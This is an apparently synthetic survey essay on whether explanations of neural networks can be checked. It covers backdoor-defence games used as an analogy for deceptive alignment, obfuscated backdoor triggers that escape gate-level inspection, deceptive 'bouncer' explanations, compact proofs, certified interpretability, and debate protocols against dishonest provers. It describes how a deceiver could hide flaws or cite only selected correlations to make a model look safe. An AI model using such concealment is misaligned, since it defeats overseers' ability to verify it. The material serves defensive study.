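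How well this works depends on how varied the possible functions are. Their VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above a threshold", d is 1, because no such rule answers 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with a probability of at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can improve this error bound by more than a constant factor. With d = 100 and ε at one in a million, the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. If d were a billion, the guarantee would exceed 50% only if the attacker changed fewer than one answer in 30 billion.

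The defender therefore does better when the hidden behaviour is rarer, whereas a critic who samples random inputs does worse. But the defender must be given the suspect input, so the method suits monitoring a model in use and is of little help to a judge who must decide beforehand whether the model will ever misbehave.

Whether a defender with limited computing power can succeed depends on the type of function. Christiano and colleagues show that if functions of a given type can be learned efficiently from examples, there is also an efficient defence. For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They leave open whether this is also true of shallow circuits.

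### A defence that reads the mechanism

For decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change the answer for fewer than one input in ten billion. The defender counts the tests that the tree applies to the suspect input and raises the alarm if there are 17 or more.

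This works because the attacker needs a long path, which ordinary inputs rarely follow. To change the answer to one input while leaving nearly all the others alone, the attacker has to single it out with many questions. Only one input in 131,072 reaches any given leaf behind 17 different questions, so even 1,000 such leaves receive less than 1% of all inputs. Counting the questions takes no longer than running the tree once, and the defender doesn't need the answer to any other input.

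Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it depends on how the function computes its output. Of their results, this is the closest to a critic who refutes an explanation by understanding the network. They have few other examples. One, found by Thomas Read, shows how an attacker can defeat a simple version of the idea. The original function takes 31 bits and outputs 1 if the last two are both 1. The altered function also outputs 1 if the first 30 are all 1, so the two functions disagree on only one of about two billion possible inputs.

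The obvious formula for the altered function contains a part that checks whether the first 30 inputs are all 1. A critic could notice that this part is active on only one input in a billion. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a critic who examines the gates one at a time finds nothing unusual. The critic can win in this case by rewriting the formula in the obvious way, which exposes the hidden check, but must first find that rewriting. An explainer who describes each gate correctly would not have told the judge anything false.

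### The bouncer problem

The backdoor defender can read the function, but someone applying for a bank loan usually sees only a decision and an explanation. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2020) compare the applicant to a guest whom a bouncer turns away from a club, giving a reason that may not be the real one.

Suppose the club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60, and the bouncer wants to hide the age rule. He tells a disguised 62-year-old that the club doesn't admit people in disguise, and tells a disguised 49-year-old that it does. Each explanation fits the decision and mentions only a permitted reason.

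A company can automate this trick. For each request, its software makes the real decision, then builds a new classifier that ignores the forbidden features and reaches the same decision about this one person. The company explains the new classifier instead of the real one. Suitable classifiers are easy to find, since exactly half of the yes-or-no classifiers that ignore the forbidden features give the desired answer to any one input. If the real classifier is a decision tree, the software can replace each question about a forbidden feature with the branch this person would have taken.

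A critic can't detect the lie from a single explanation, because an honest company that used the substitute classifier would have given the same one. The critic can detect it by finding an incoherent pair, which is two people who have identical permitted features but receive different decisions. Le Merrer and Tredan prove that such a pair exists whenever a classifier bases decisions on forbidden features. In the worst case, though, the critic has to try every possible input to find one.

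To see how long the search takes in a more ordinary case, they trained 30 small neural networks to rate bank customers as good or bad credit risks. The data described 1,000 customers by 24 features, four of which counted as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature), age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. They then swapped forbidden features between real customers. Swapping all four changed the rating 4.25% of the time, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time.

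A critic who wants a 99% chance of exposing the lie needs about 106 pairs at the 4.25% rate and about 1,700 at the 0.27% rate, by the same calculation as for a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million. Le Merrer and Tredan give 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%. Either way, the critic has to do far more work than the company, which needs no search at all, but a determined critic can do it. The company can make the search harder by limiting how many requests each person may submit.

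The number of pairs the critic needs depends mainly on how much the forbidden feature matters. Suppose a classifier accepts half of the favoured group, and never rejects anyone in that group whom it would accept if they were in the other group. If it accepts 40% of the other group, 10% of the pairs are incoherent, and 44 pairs give the critic a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it accepts 49.95%, only one pair in 2,000 is incoherent, and the critic needs about 9,200 pairs for the same chance. Finding an incoherent pair proves that the company's explanations were false, but failing to find one in thousands of attempts doesn't prove that they were true.

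The critic of a mechanistic explanation is in a better position. The trick requires a new substitute classifier for each request, so a judge can prevent it by requiring the explainer to give one explanation for all inputs in advance. The critic also has a copy of the network and can read the score behind each decision. Changing a forbidden feature may shift the score slightly in a single run, even if thousands of such changes would be needed before a decision flipped. This doesn't help if the feature affects the score only in rare combinations with others, in which case the critic must again search for a witness.

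### From the hardest networks to trained ones

The hardness results don't describe any network that somebody trained to do a job. The network in the proof about acquaintances encodes a deliberately difficult puzzle. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every network if P ≠ NP, but one could still work for nearly all the networks people want to explain. Satisfiability, for example, is as hard in the worst case as anything in NP, yet programs solve many large practical examples.

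Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything more favourable. They also cite experiments in which methods for finding circuits returned unfaithful or unnecessarily large ones, which they take as evidence that real networks are hard too. That evidence is weak, because methods can fail for other reasons, and a better method might succeed on the same networks. For example, Geng and colleagues found that setting activations outside the circuit to zero can make a good circuit score worse than a bad one.

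They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Redundancy is one candidate, because a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if there are many of them. But those circuits may be competing explanations of the same behaviour. Redundancy therefore helps an explainer, honest or not, while the critic has more backup pathways to uncover before they can show what an explanation left out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the hardness results but still pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

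Christiano and colleagues use their backdoor game as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the results as limited by the strength of that analogy. The inputs on which a trained model misbehaves depend on its architecture and training data, not on a random draw. A defence that learns what normal answers look like is also less convincing here, because a similar learning process produced the misbehaviour.

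Christiano and colleagues use a cryptographic construction to show that general circuits can't be defended, but they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, and point out that trained networks are already hard to reverse-engineer. However, the critic of a trained model may have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a full record of training. Even in the cryptographic case, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. A judge who wants to keep refutation feasible therefore has good reason to require access to training records as well as the finished weights.

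### A deceiver who doesn't know the flaw either

Worst-case hardness for the critic doesn't necessarily make deception easy, because it guarantees only that some hard networks exist. The deceiver must be able to produce one on demand or happen to receive one. Cryptographers also have to produce hard instances, so they need an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that some problems are hard in typical cases and come with a secret known to whoever created them.

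The deceiver's advantage is greatest when they already know what they are hiding. The bouncer knows the age rule, and the attacker in the backdoor game knows the trigger. Similarly, an explainer who has seen a model misbehave on one rare input can leave that behavior out of the explanation with no effort.

An explainer with no inside knowledge of somebody else's network can't lie so precisely. If they claim that no circuit of fewer than 50 neurons is enough, they don't know whether the claim is false, because finding out would mean solving the same problem that the critic can't solve. To hide a model's use of postcodes, they would first have to discover that it uses them. If that takes a long investigation, the investigation is part of the effort the deception requires, and a critic with the same tools can carry it out too.

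Such an explainer can still bluff by asserting that a circuit is the smallest possible or that a unit never fires. Making these claims takes no work, and the critic may be unable to refute either one if it is false. The explainer can't control which claims are false, so bluffing is a poor way to conceal a particular fact, but it may be enough to persuade a judge that a model is safe when nobody knows whether it is. An honest explainer who believes the same claim but can't prove it would give the judge the same explanation.

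## What does it cost to prove that an explanation is true?

A judge may be unable to tell a bluffing explainer from an honest one by the explanation alone, but could ask both for a proof. Under a certificate rule, the judge rejects any explanation that lacks a proof a computer can check. Making a false claim hard to refute then doesn't help a deceiver, because a false claim has no valid proof. The rule helps only if honest explainers can prove their claims. So far, researchers have done this for very small networks and for narrow claims about somewhat larger ones.

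### How an explanation becomes a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate the models are. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks, and its task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

A proof of this kind has two parts. The first is a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. If the program returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs. A judge has to check the argument only once and can then run the program on any network of the same design.

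The explanation makes the program shorter. If the explanation is that some part of the network hardly matters, the program assumes that this part always does as much damage as it could, rather than computing what it does on each input. Gross and colleagues call this assumption a pessimal ablation. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because if the neglected part does matter, its worst case is bad and the program returns a low number.

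Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because a record of those operations is much longer than the argument. This measure does not include the time researchers spend finding the argument.

### Brute force against structure

The trained networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Suppose a simplified network follows this ratio exactly and outputs the number that receives the most attention in total. A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of four numbers.

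A much shorter proof uses the structure. The largest number in a sequence appears at least once, and any other number appears at most three times. The network therefore picks the largest number whenever it gives that number more than three times as much attention as the number just below it. Checking this takes 63 divisions, one for each pair of neighbouring numbers. If every ratio is above 3, the network is right on all 16,777,216 sequences.

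Now suppose that 41 gets only 2.5 times as much attention as 40. A simple program could count all 285,935 sequences whose largest number is 41 as wrong and return 98.3%. The network fails only on the four orderings of one 41 and three 40s. A longer program could detect this and return a number much closer to the true accuracy.

With ten numbers in each sequence, brute force would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while the structural proof would still take 63 divisions. But the largest number might then have to outweigh nine copies of its neighbour, so each ratio would have to be above 9. A network with ratios of 3.4 would fail this test even if it nearly always gave the right answer.

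### What 151 small transformers showed

In the real networks, positions and other small terms also affect the output. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tried 102 ways of proving a bound. Brute force gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The next proof relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that mixing several smaller numbers in a sequence is never worse for the network than repeating the most harmful of them. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

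Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. One such proof takes about two million operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. Across all their proofs, Gross and colleagues found that shorter ones gave weaker guarantees. At a given length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. However, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantee, even for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

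A guarantee of 95.3% leaves out 4.7% of the inputs, or nearly 800,000 sequences. A harmful behaviour that occurs on one input in a million could easily be among them. The proof also certifies the network's accuracy rather than the explanation itself, since brute force gives the best guarantee without any explanation. The evidence for the explanation is that it makes the proof much shorter without weakening the guarantee too much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations because the method takes into account many of the qualities of a good scientific explanation.

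### Why small errors spoil short proofs

A short proof has to assume the worst about whatever it doesn't check. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but a program that checks each part separately has to allow for y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, so it concludes that the score could fall by 10. In the two-million-operation proof, an algebraic step that keeps track of such a shared quantity raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

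That step works because researchers know how the two parts are related, but in other cases they often don't. If an explanation leaves out 10,000 effects of size 0.01 and their signs are random, the total is typically about 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 100. An honest explainer may be right that the effects mostly cancel, but can't prove it without showing why.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three matrices that together determine the attention scores. Each simplification caused a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the guarantee became trivial. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

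The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error at each layer by multiplying the previous bound by the most that the layer can stretch a difference, then adding the layer's own error. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, though the actual error might still be close to 0.01.

### From hand-written proofs to automatic ones

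Later work extended compact proofs to networks with MLP blocks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers and start again from zero after a fixed limit, as a clock does. Checking an MLP block on every input takes operations proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. The aim was to reduce this to their sum. For 10,000 inputs and 50,000 weights, that would mean about 60,000 operations instead of 500 million. The reduction relies on the explanation that the neurons together approximate an integral, as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. A proof can then bound the error of the approximation from the weights.

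Compact proofs can also help compare explanations. Wu and colleagues pointed out that two teams had explained the same kind of network in incompatible ways, and showed that a more detailed explanation gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. A judge could compare these guarantees to choose between rival explanations that pass the ordinary tests.

In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a procedure that could make this unnecessary. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The procedure turns any such list into a proof about the model it came from.

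In practice, the guarantee is informative for a single MLP block but still vacuous for a whole model, meaning that it rules nothing out. Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The strongest feature's share of the input to the average neuron rose from 30% to 80%, which makes the explanation easier to prove, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error also rose by about 20%.

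### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers try to prove that a circuit matches the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for small image classifiers. Like ACDC, its algorithm removes one part of the network at a time, but before each removal a verifier checks that the circuit's output scores will stay within a set tolerance of the full network's. The check covers every possible image in a small region around the given images, whereas sampling can test only some of them.

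The table compares this method with an otherwise identical one that tests only sampled images. The components are neurons for the handwritten digits, and filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) for the other images.

| Images | Time with sampling | Time with proof | Components, sampling / proof | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% |
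| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% |

The proofs took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling, but all the resulting circuits held throughout the region and were only slightly larger. Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in it, so a judge who relied on sampling would have accepted many claims that are false for images very close to the tested ones.

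A second guarantee covers every value that the activations outside the circuit can take on inputs from the region, rather than only zero or an average. Checking this took about 90 minutes per circuit for the photographs. Of the circuits found by setting the outside activations to zero, only 46.4% passed. With this check, a verifier would also catch a deceiver who presents one of two redundant components as the whole mechanism, as long as the region includes inputs on which the other component behaves differently.

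The same study shows why removing components one at a time may not expose padding. In its example, a network outputs its second input, x₂, by combining several parts with XOR. One circuit contains a part that computes x₂ and two parts that each compute x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit outputs x₂. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, which suggests that every part is needed, but removing both copies of x₁ together does not.

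Proving that no smaller faithful circuit exists is usually hard, but blocking sets can make it easier. A blocking set is a group of components, at least one of which must appear in every faithful circuit. If three blocking sets have no members in common, a faithful circuit needs at least three components. The researchers searched for blocking sets with up to three members. In some runs, the minimum size implied by these sets equalled the size of the circuit they had found, so no smaller one could exist. The method works only if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which the two guarantees ensure under certain conditions.

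### Certificates for language models

Language models are larger, so the claims that researchers can certify about them are narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) certifies that statements such as "this head attends most to this word" hold under all small changes to the numbers that represent the words.

Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its first occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head did this every time and the other did it 36 times. The researchers then allowed tiny changes to the input, much smaller than the difference between a word and its nearest neighbour. They could certify that the first head's main target stays the same in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for the second head in only one. They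 could therefore certify a claim about both heads in only that sentence.

A claim can be true even if the method fails to certify it. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. An extensive search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so about half of the cases were neither proved nor refuted. For deeper layers, the method estimates one error term from samples and enlarges the estimate by a safety factor. A judge who insists on strict proof would have to accept the looser bound that Zhang and colleagues derive without sampling.

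Researchers can get more certificates by changing the model until proof becomes feasible. Somani (2026) did this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* with a model about the size of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing a single or double closing quotation mark. He trained the model with functions that are easier to verify, removed some of its operations, and replaced attention heads with short programs. The final circuit had three connections. A solver proved in 67 seconds that the circuit makes the right choice on 1,280 specified prompts, that each connection matters, and that small disturbances to its final state don't change the answer.

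Somani stresses that this proof applies to the model he constructed, not the original one. The approach worked less well on a very similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, where the only exact circuit he found kept all 144 attention heads.

Somani also experimented with a much smaller model, replacing a head with a program and then retraining the model. The retrained model did the task correctly again but bypassed the program. An explainer could present such a program as the mechanism even though the model no longer depends on it. For the larger model, he prevented this bypass by freezing everything except the weights that carry the program's output.

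### Certifying the replacement network

Many explanations describe a replacement network, so a certificate also has to limit how far the replacement can differ from the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows why testing on ordinary text isn't enough. In one example, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen indicate danger. After a slight rewording, they indicate workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. In the most affected layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could change more than half of the 20 strongest features of a sparse autoencoder.

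Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the largest difference between each layer and its replacement over a whole region of activations around a sentence. The bound was large and grew in later layers. They also searched for inputs that produce a large difference, and those differences grew too, so at least part of the bound's growth reflects a real increase in the difference.

They then retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep the difference small over the whole region, which lowered the certified bound by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features at a time, about 14 on average, which made it easier to interpret.

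The explanation was still fragile. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the strongest when the sentence was reworded. Some of this fragility probably comes from the model, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. If a model reacts differently to two versions of a sentence, an accurate explanation should differ too, so nobody can certify that it stays the same.

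These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Current verifiers can't follow a region of inputs through a whole language model, because the bounds become too loose and the model is too large. Ladner and Althoff therefore built each region from the activations that a sample of paraphrases produced, so they haven't proved that every paraphrase stays inside it. They propose to link the layers by proving that all possible outputs of one layer fall within the region certified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region was about five times too small for this.

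### Heuristic arguments

If worst-case assumptions make proofs too weak, a judge could accept a reasoned estimate of what usually happens. Gross and colleagues suggest this to avoid the build-up of small errors. It would rely on heuristic arguments (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*), whose estimates later arguments can overturn.

The main assumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a summary of the same work, expresses this as E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average. A heuristic estimator is a program that makes such estimates by deduction, without needing to sample, and revises them when it receives new arguments. ARC's *Research update* gives the example of estimating the probability that some 256-bit input to a standard hash function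 produces an output of all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, each with one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of giving that output, so the estimate is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, though nobody knows how to prove the answer.

Twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, show how new arguments change an estimate. The American Mathematical Society's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* starts from the fact that about one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in (ln x)² cases, which gives about 162 pairs below 10,000. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which doubles the estimate to 324. If the two were independent, neither would be a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases, but the true share is 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter, to 243. The same correction for all larger primes gives 214, compared with the actual number of 205.

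A deceptive explainer could exploit this method by reporting only some of the correlations. Someone who mentions only odd numbers estimates 324 pairs, which is far too high, and someone who mentions only multiples of 3 estimates 122, which is far too low. Both arguments are correct but incomplete. Similarly, an explainer who wants a model to seem safe could report only the correlations that make a catastrophe less likely.

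The theory doesn't yet deal with this. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presumes that variables are independent "until an argument to the contrary is presented", but doesn't specify who will present it. The main open problem for Christiano, Neyman and Xu was whether any estimator can accept the valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Even a solution might not stop an explainer who presents only selected arguments, since those arguments are all valid.

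*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If further arguments will predictably raise an estimate, the estimator should raise it now. A judge who knows that an explainer wants a low number could likewise adjust upwards, but the right adjustment depends on the correlations the explainer left out. The critic therefore has to find them, which is easy for odd numbers but might take a billion runs for conditions that rarely occur together.

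### Does every regularity have a short explanation?

A certificate rule would be fairer if honest explainers could always find an argument to offer, even when there is no proof. The hope that they can rests on an idea ARC credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that a very unlikely pattern in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose input can always be recovered from their output.

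The conjecture is about circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect this to happen for about 1,024 inputs, and the chance that it happens for none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property therefore almost certainly has some special structure.

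According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. The program accepts every circuit with the property when given suitable advice, but rejects at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. Neyman reports that small circuits with the property, generated by a method a reader had suggested, had an obvious structure that explained the property. The conjecture matters for explaining networks because a trained network's good performance would also be an extraordinary coincidence if its weights were random.

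Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't give a judge a certificate, because the program could accept up to 1% of random circuits although almost none of them have the property. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that an additional assumption would make this share arbitrarily small. But a deceiver could try to build a circuit that the program wrongly accepts instead of choosing one at random. The conjecture also doesn't guarantee that an honest explainer can find the advice in a reasonable time, only that it exists.

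### What the certificate rule would cost

Current methods can't prove most of the claims researchers would like to make about large models. A judge applying the rule would have rejected 58.9% of the claims about GPT-2 medium, although the search had found counterexamples to at most 9.1%. The judge would reject almost every explanation of a whole language model, true or false, because compact proofs don't yet guarantee anything about models of that kind.

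The harm done by rejecting a true but unproven explanation depends on whether the judge can also refuse to approve the model. If the judge can, requiring proof errs on the side of caution and gives developers a reason to build models that are easier to verify. Somani's model predicted text only slightly worse than an ordinary model of the same size, but certifying a single simple behaviour still took a great deal of work. If people will use a model whatever the judge decides, rejecting a true explanation only leaves the judge knowing less about that model.

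The rule also doesn't stop an explainer from proving something true but irrelevant. A certificate may cover only 1,280 prompts, a tiny region around some images, or an average that hides rare failures, so the judge has to specify in advance what the explainer must prove. A stricter claim is harder to misuse, but fewer honest explainers will be able to prove it.

A judge could instead demand proof only for claims that a critic can't realistically test, such as that a model never sends a password to a stranger. A critic can check claims about ordinary inputs by running the network, so a proof would add little there. But the claims that most need proof cover the most inputs and usually depend on many layers at once, and current proofs are weakest for such claims.

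## Can debate rules put the cost back on the explainer?

Changing the rules of the debate is a milder remedy than demanding proofs. The aim is that a debater gains nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. One protocol requires the explainer to write out the whole argument. Two later protocols let a critic win without knowing where the flaw is.

### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, one debater writes out an entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other picks one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

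*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system has to discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgement. It therefore predicts what an expert would say about each study. If its opponent disputes one of these predictions, the judge asks an expert that one question.

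The protocol assumes that both debaters can predict a person's verdict on any single step. A critic can then find the false step among a million by checking each one, which takes about as much work as writing them did. The trick with RSA-2048 fails under these rules because nobody can judge directly whether a 617-digit number has a prime factor below X. The dishonest debater would have to write out the trial divisions, and there could be about 10³⁰⁵ of them.

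People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so in another version the debater states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. A random draw with that probability then fixes the answer, and both sides contribute to the draw so that neither can rig it. If the critic challenges a probability, the judge estimates it by asking the same question many times. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the number of repetitions as 192d² log 100, where d is about 150 times K, and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final answer. Even for K = 1, this comes to 20 to 30 million judgements. The number is constant, as promised, but no group of people could make that many judgements. However, constants in proofs are often much larger than a practical version would need.

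The length of the written argument is a more basic problem. Suppose an AI system reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. If the debaters expanded only the disputed step, they would write just 2,000, but the critic would first have to choose which of the original 1,000 to dispute, and no person can check those directly. As in other obfuscated arguments, one of the steps may be false without either debater knowing which.

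An explainer could satisfy the rule by listing every addition and multiplication a network performs on one input. A computer could find any error in the list by comparing it with a real run. But the list repeats the computation without explaining it, and a claim about every input would require one list per input, which amounts to a brute-force proof.

### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. The prover has the explainer's role and splits claims into smaller ones. The estimator has the critic's role but never has to point to a flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

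1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives a probability p that it is true.
2. The prover says whether p is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
4. A computer draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim with these probabilities. It combines the draws by a rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as "the claim is true if all the subclaims are".
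5. The result counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If it differs from p in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, whose probability becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2. After d rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and the verdict takes the place of the computer's result.

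The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a draw with probability p agrees with their claim. Points are worth more in each successive round, so a debater's small early gains can't make up for being caught at the end.

### One false claim among ten

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a composite number has no factors, and splits this into ten subclaims, each that a different interval contains no factors. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator has run a primality test, so it knows the main claim is false and sets p to 0.

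The estimator now gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, but makes the chances depend on one another. The first subclaim is false with probability 1/10. If it is true, the second is false with probability 1/9, and so on. If the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. Every draw therefore contains exactly one false subclaim, which agrees with p = 0 and leaves the prover no inconsistency to exploit. If the ten chances were independent, all the subclaims would be true in 35% of draws, and the prover could gain points by claiming that p is too low.

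The prover has to pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's 90% is too high or too low. If they say "too low" and the judge checks it, they gain 0.1 points in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. With q subclaims, the estimator gives each a probability of 1 − 1/q, so its estimate for a true subclaim is off by only 1/q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this error shrinks to 1/q² if the prover hides the flaw again in the next round. Honest debaters lost in the 2020 experiments because they had to guess where the flaw was, whereas these rules make a lying prover guess.

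### When small doubts add up

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim. They set p to 0 and give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false, arranged so that every draw contains one false subclaim. An honest prover who knows that all the subclaims are true can call any of the estimates too low, but gains only 1/q.

The resulting damage depends on how the subclaims support the claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the claim's probability is off by at most ρε. The estimator may make errors on different subclaims together or separately, whichever does more harm.

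By this definition, a conjunction, meaning a claim that needs all q of its steps to be true, has ρ = q. An estimator can make one randomly chosen step false with a total probability of qε, which puts each step's probability off by ε and the claim's off by qε. No estimator can make the claim's error larger while keeping each step's within ε, because the chance that at least one step is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

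A claim that rests on a majority can be much more stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most published studies support it. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If an estimator makes a random quarter of them all wrong at once with probability 4ε, its estimate for each study is off by only ε, so ρ = 4. In general, if n interchangeable subclaims are true and m of them would have to be false to overturn the claim, then ρ = n/m.

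| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 studies, all 99 in favour | 50 of 99 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 880 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 | 310 million |
| Ten steps, all necessary | 1 of 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 99 steps, all necessary | 1 of 99 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

The last column matters because training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the debaters get a useful signal, and here d is 5. A critic who picked subclaims at random would need about q^d debates. For 99 steps that are all necessary, the two numbers are the same, so the new rules don't reduce the number of debates needed.

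The July 2026 version corrects the 2025 preprint's definition of stability. The preprint limited the estimator's error on each subclaim separately for every possible outcome of the earlier draws, and required ρ to be less than 1. This limit is too weak. Suppose, for example, that 99 studies all support a claim, and the estimator assigns a 10% probability to all 99 being wrong together. Each study's estimate is then off by ten percentage points on average, and the majority fails in 10% of draws. The preprint's definition covers only errors that stay small whatever the earlier outcomes, such as independent 10% errors, with which a majority of 99 would almost never fail. It doesn't cover this estimator, which is completely wrong about the other 98 studies once the first has been drawn as false. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability, so ρ must be at least 1 if any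 set of errors could overturn the claim.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for honest provers and another against dishonest ones. The first, completeness, means that an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable at every split, the prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever the estimator does.

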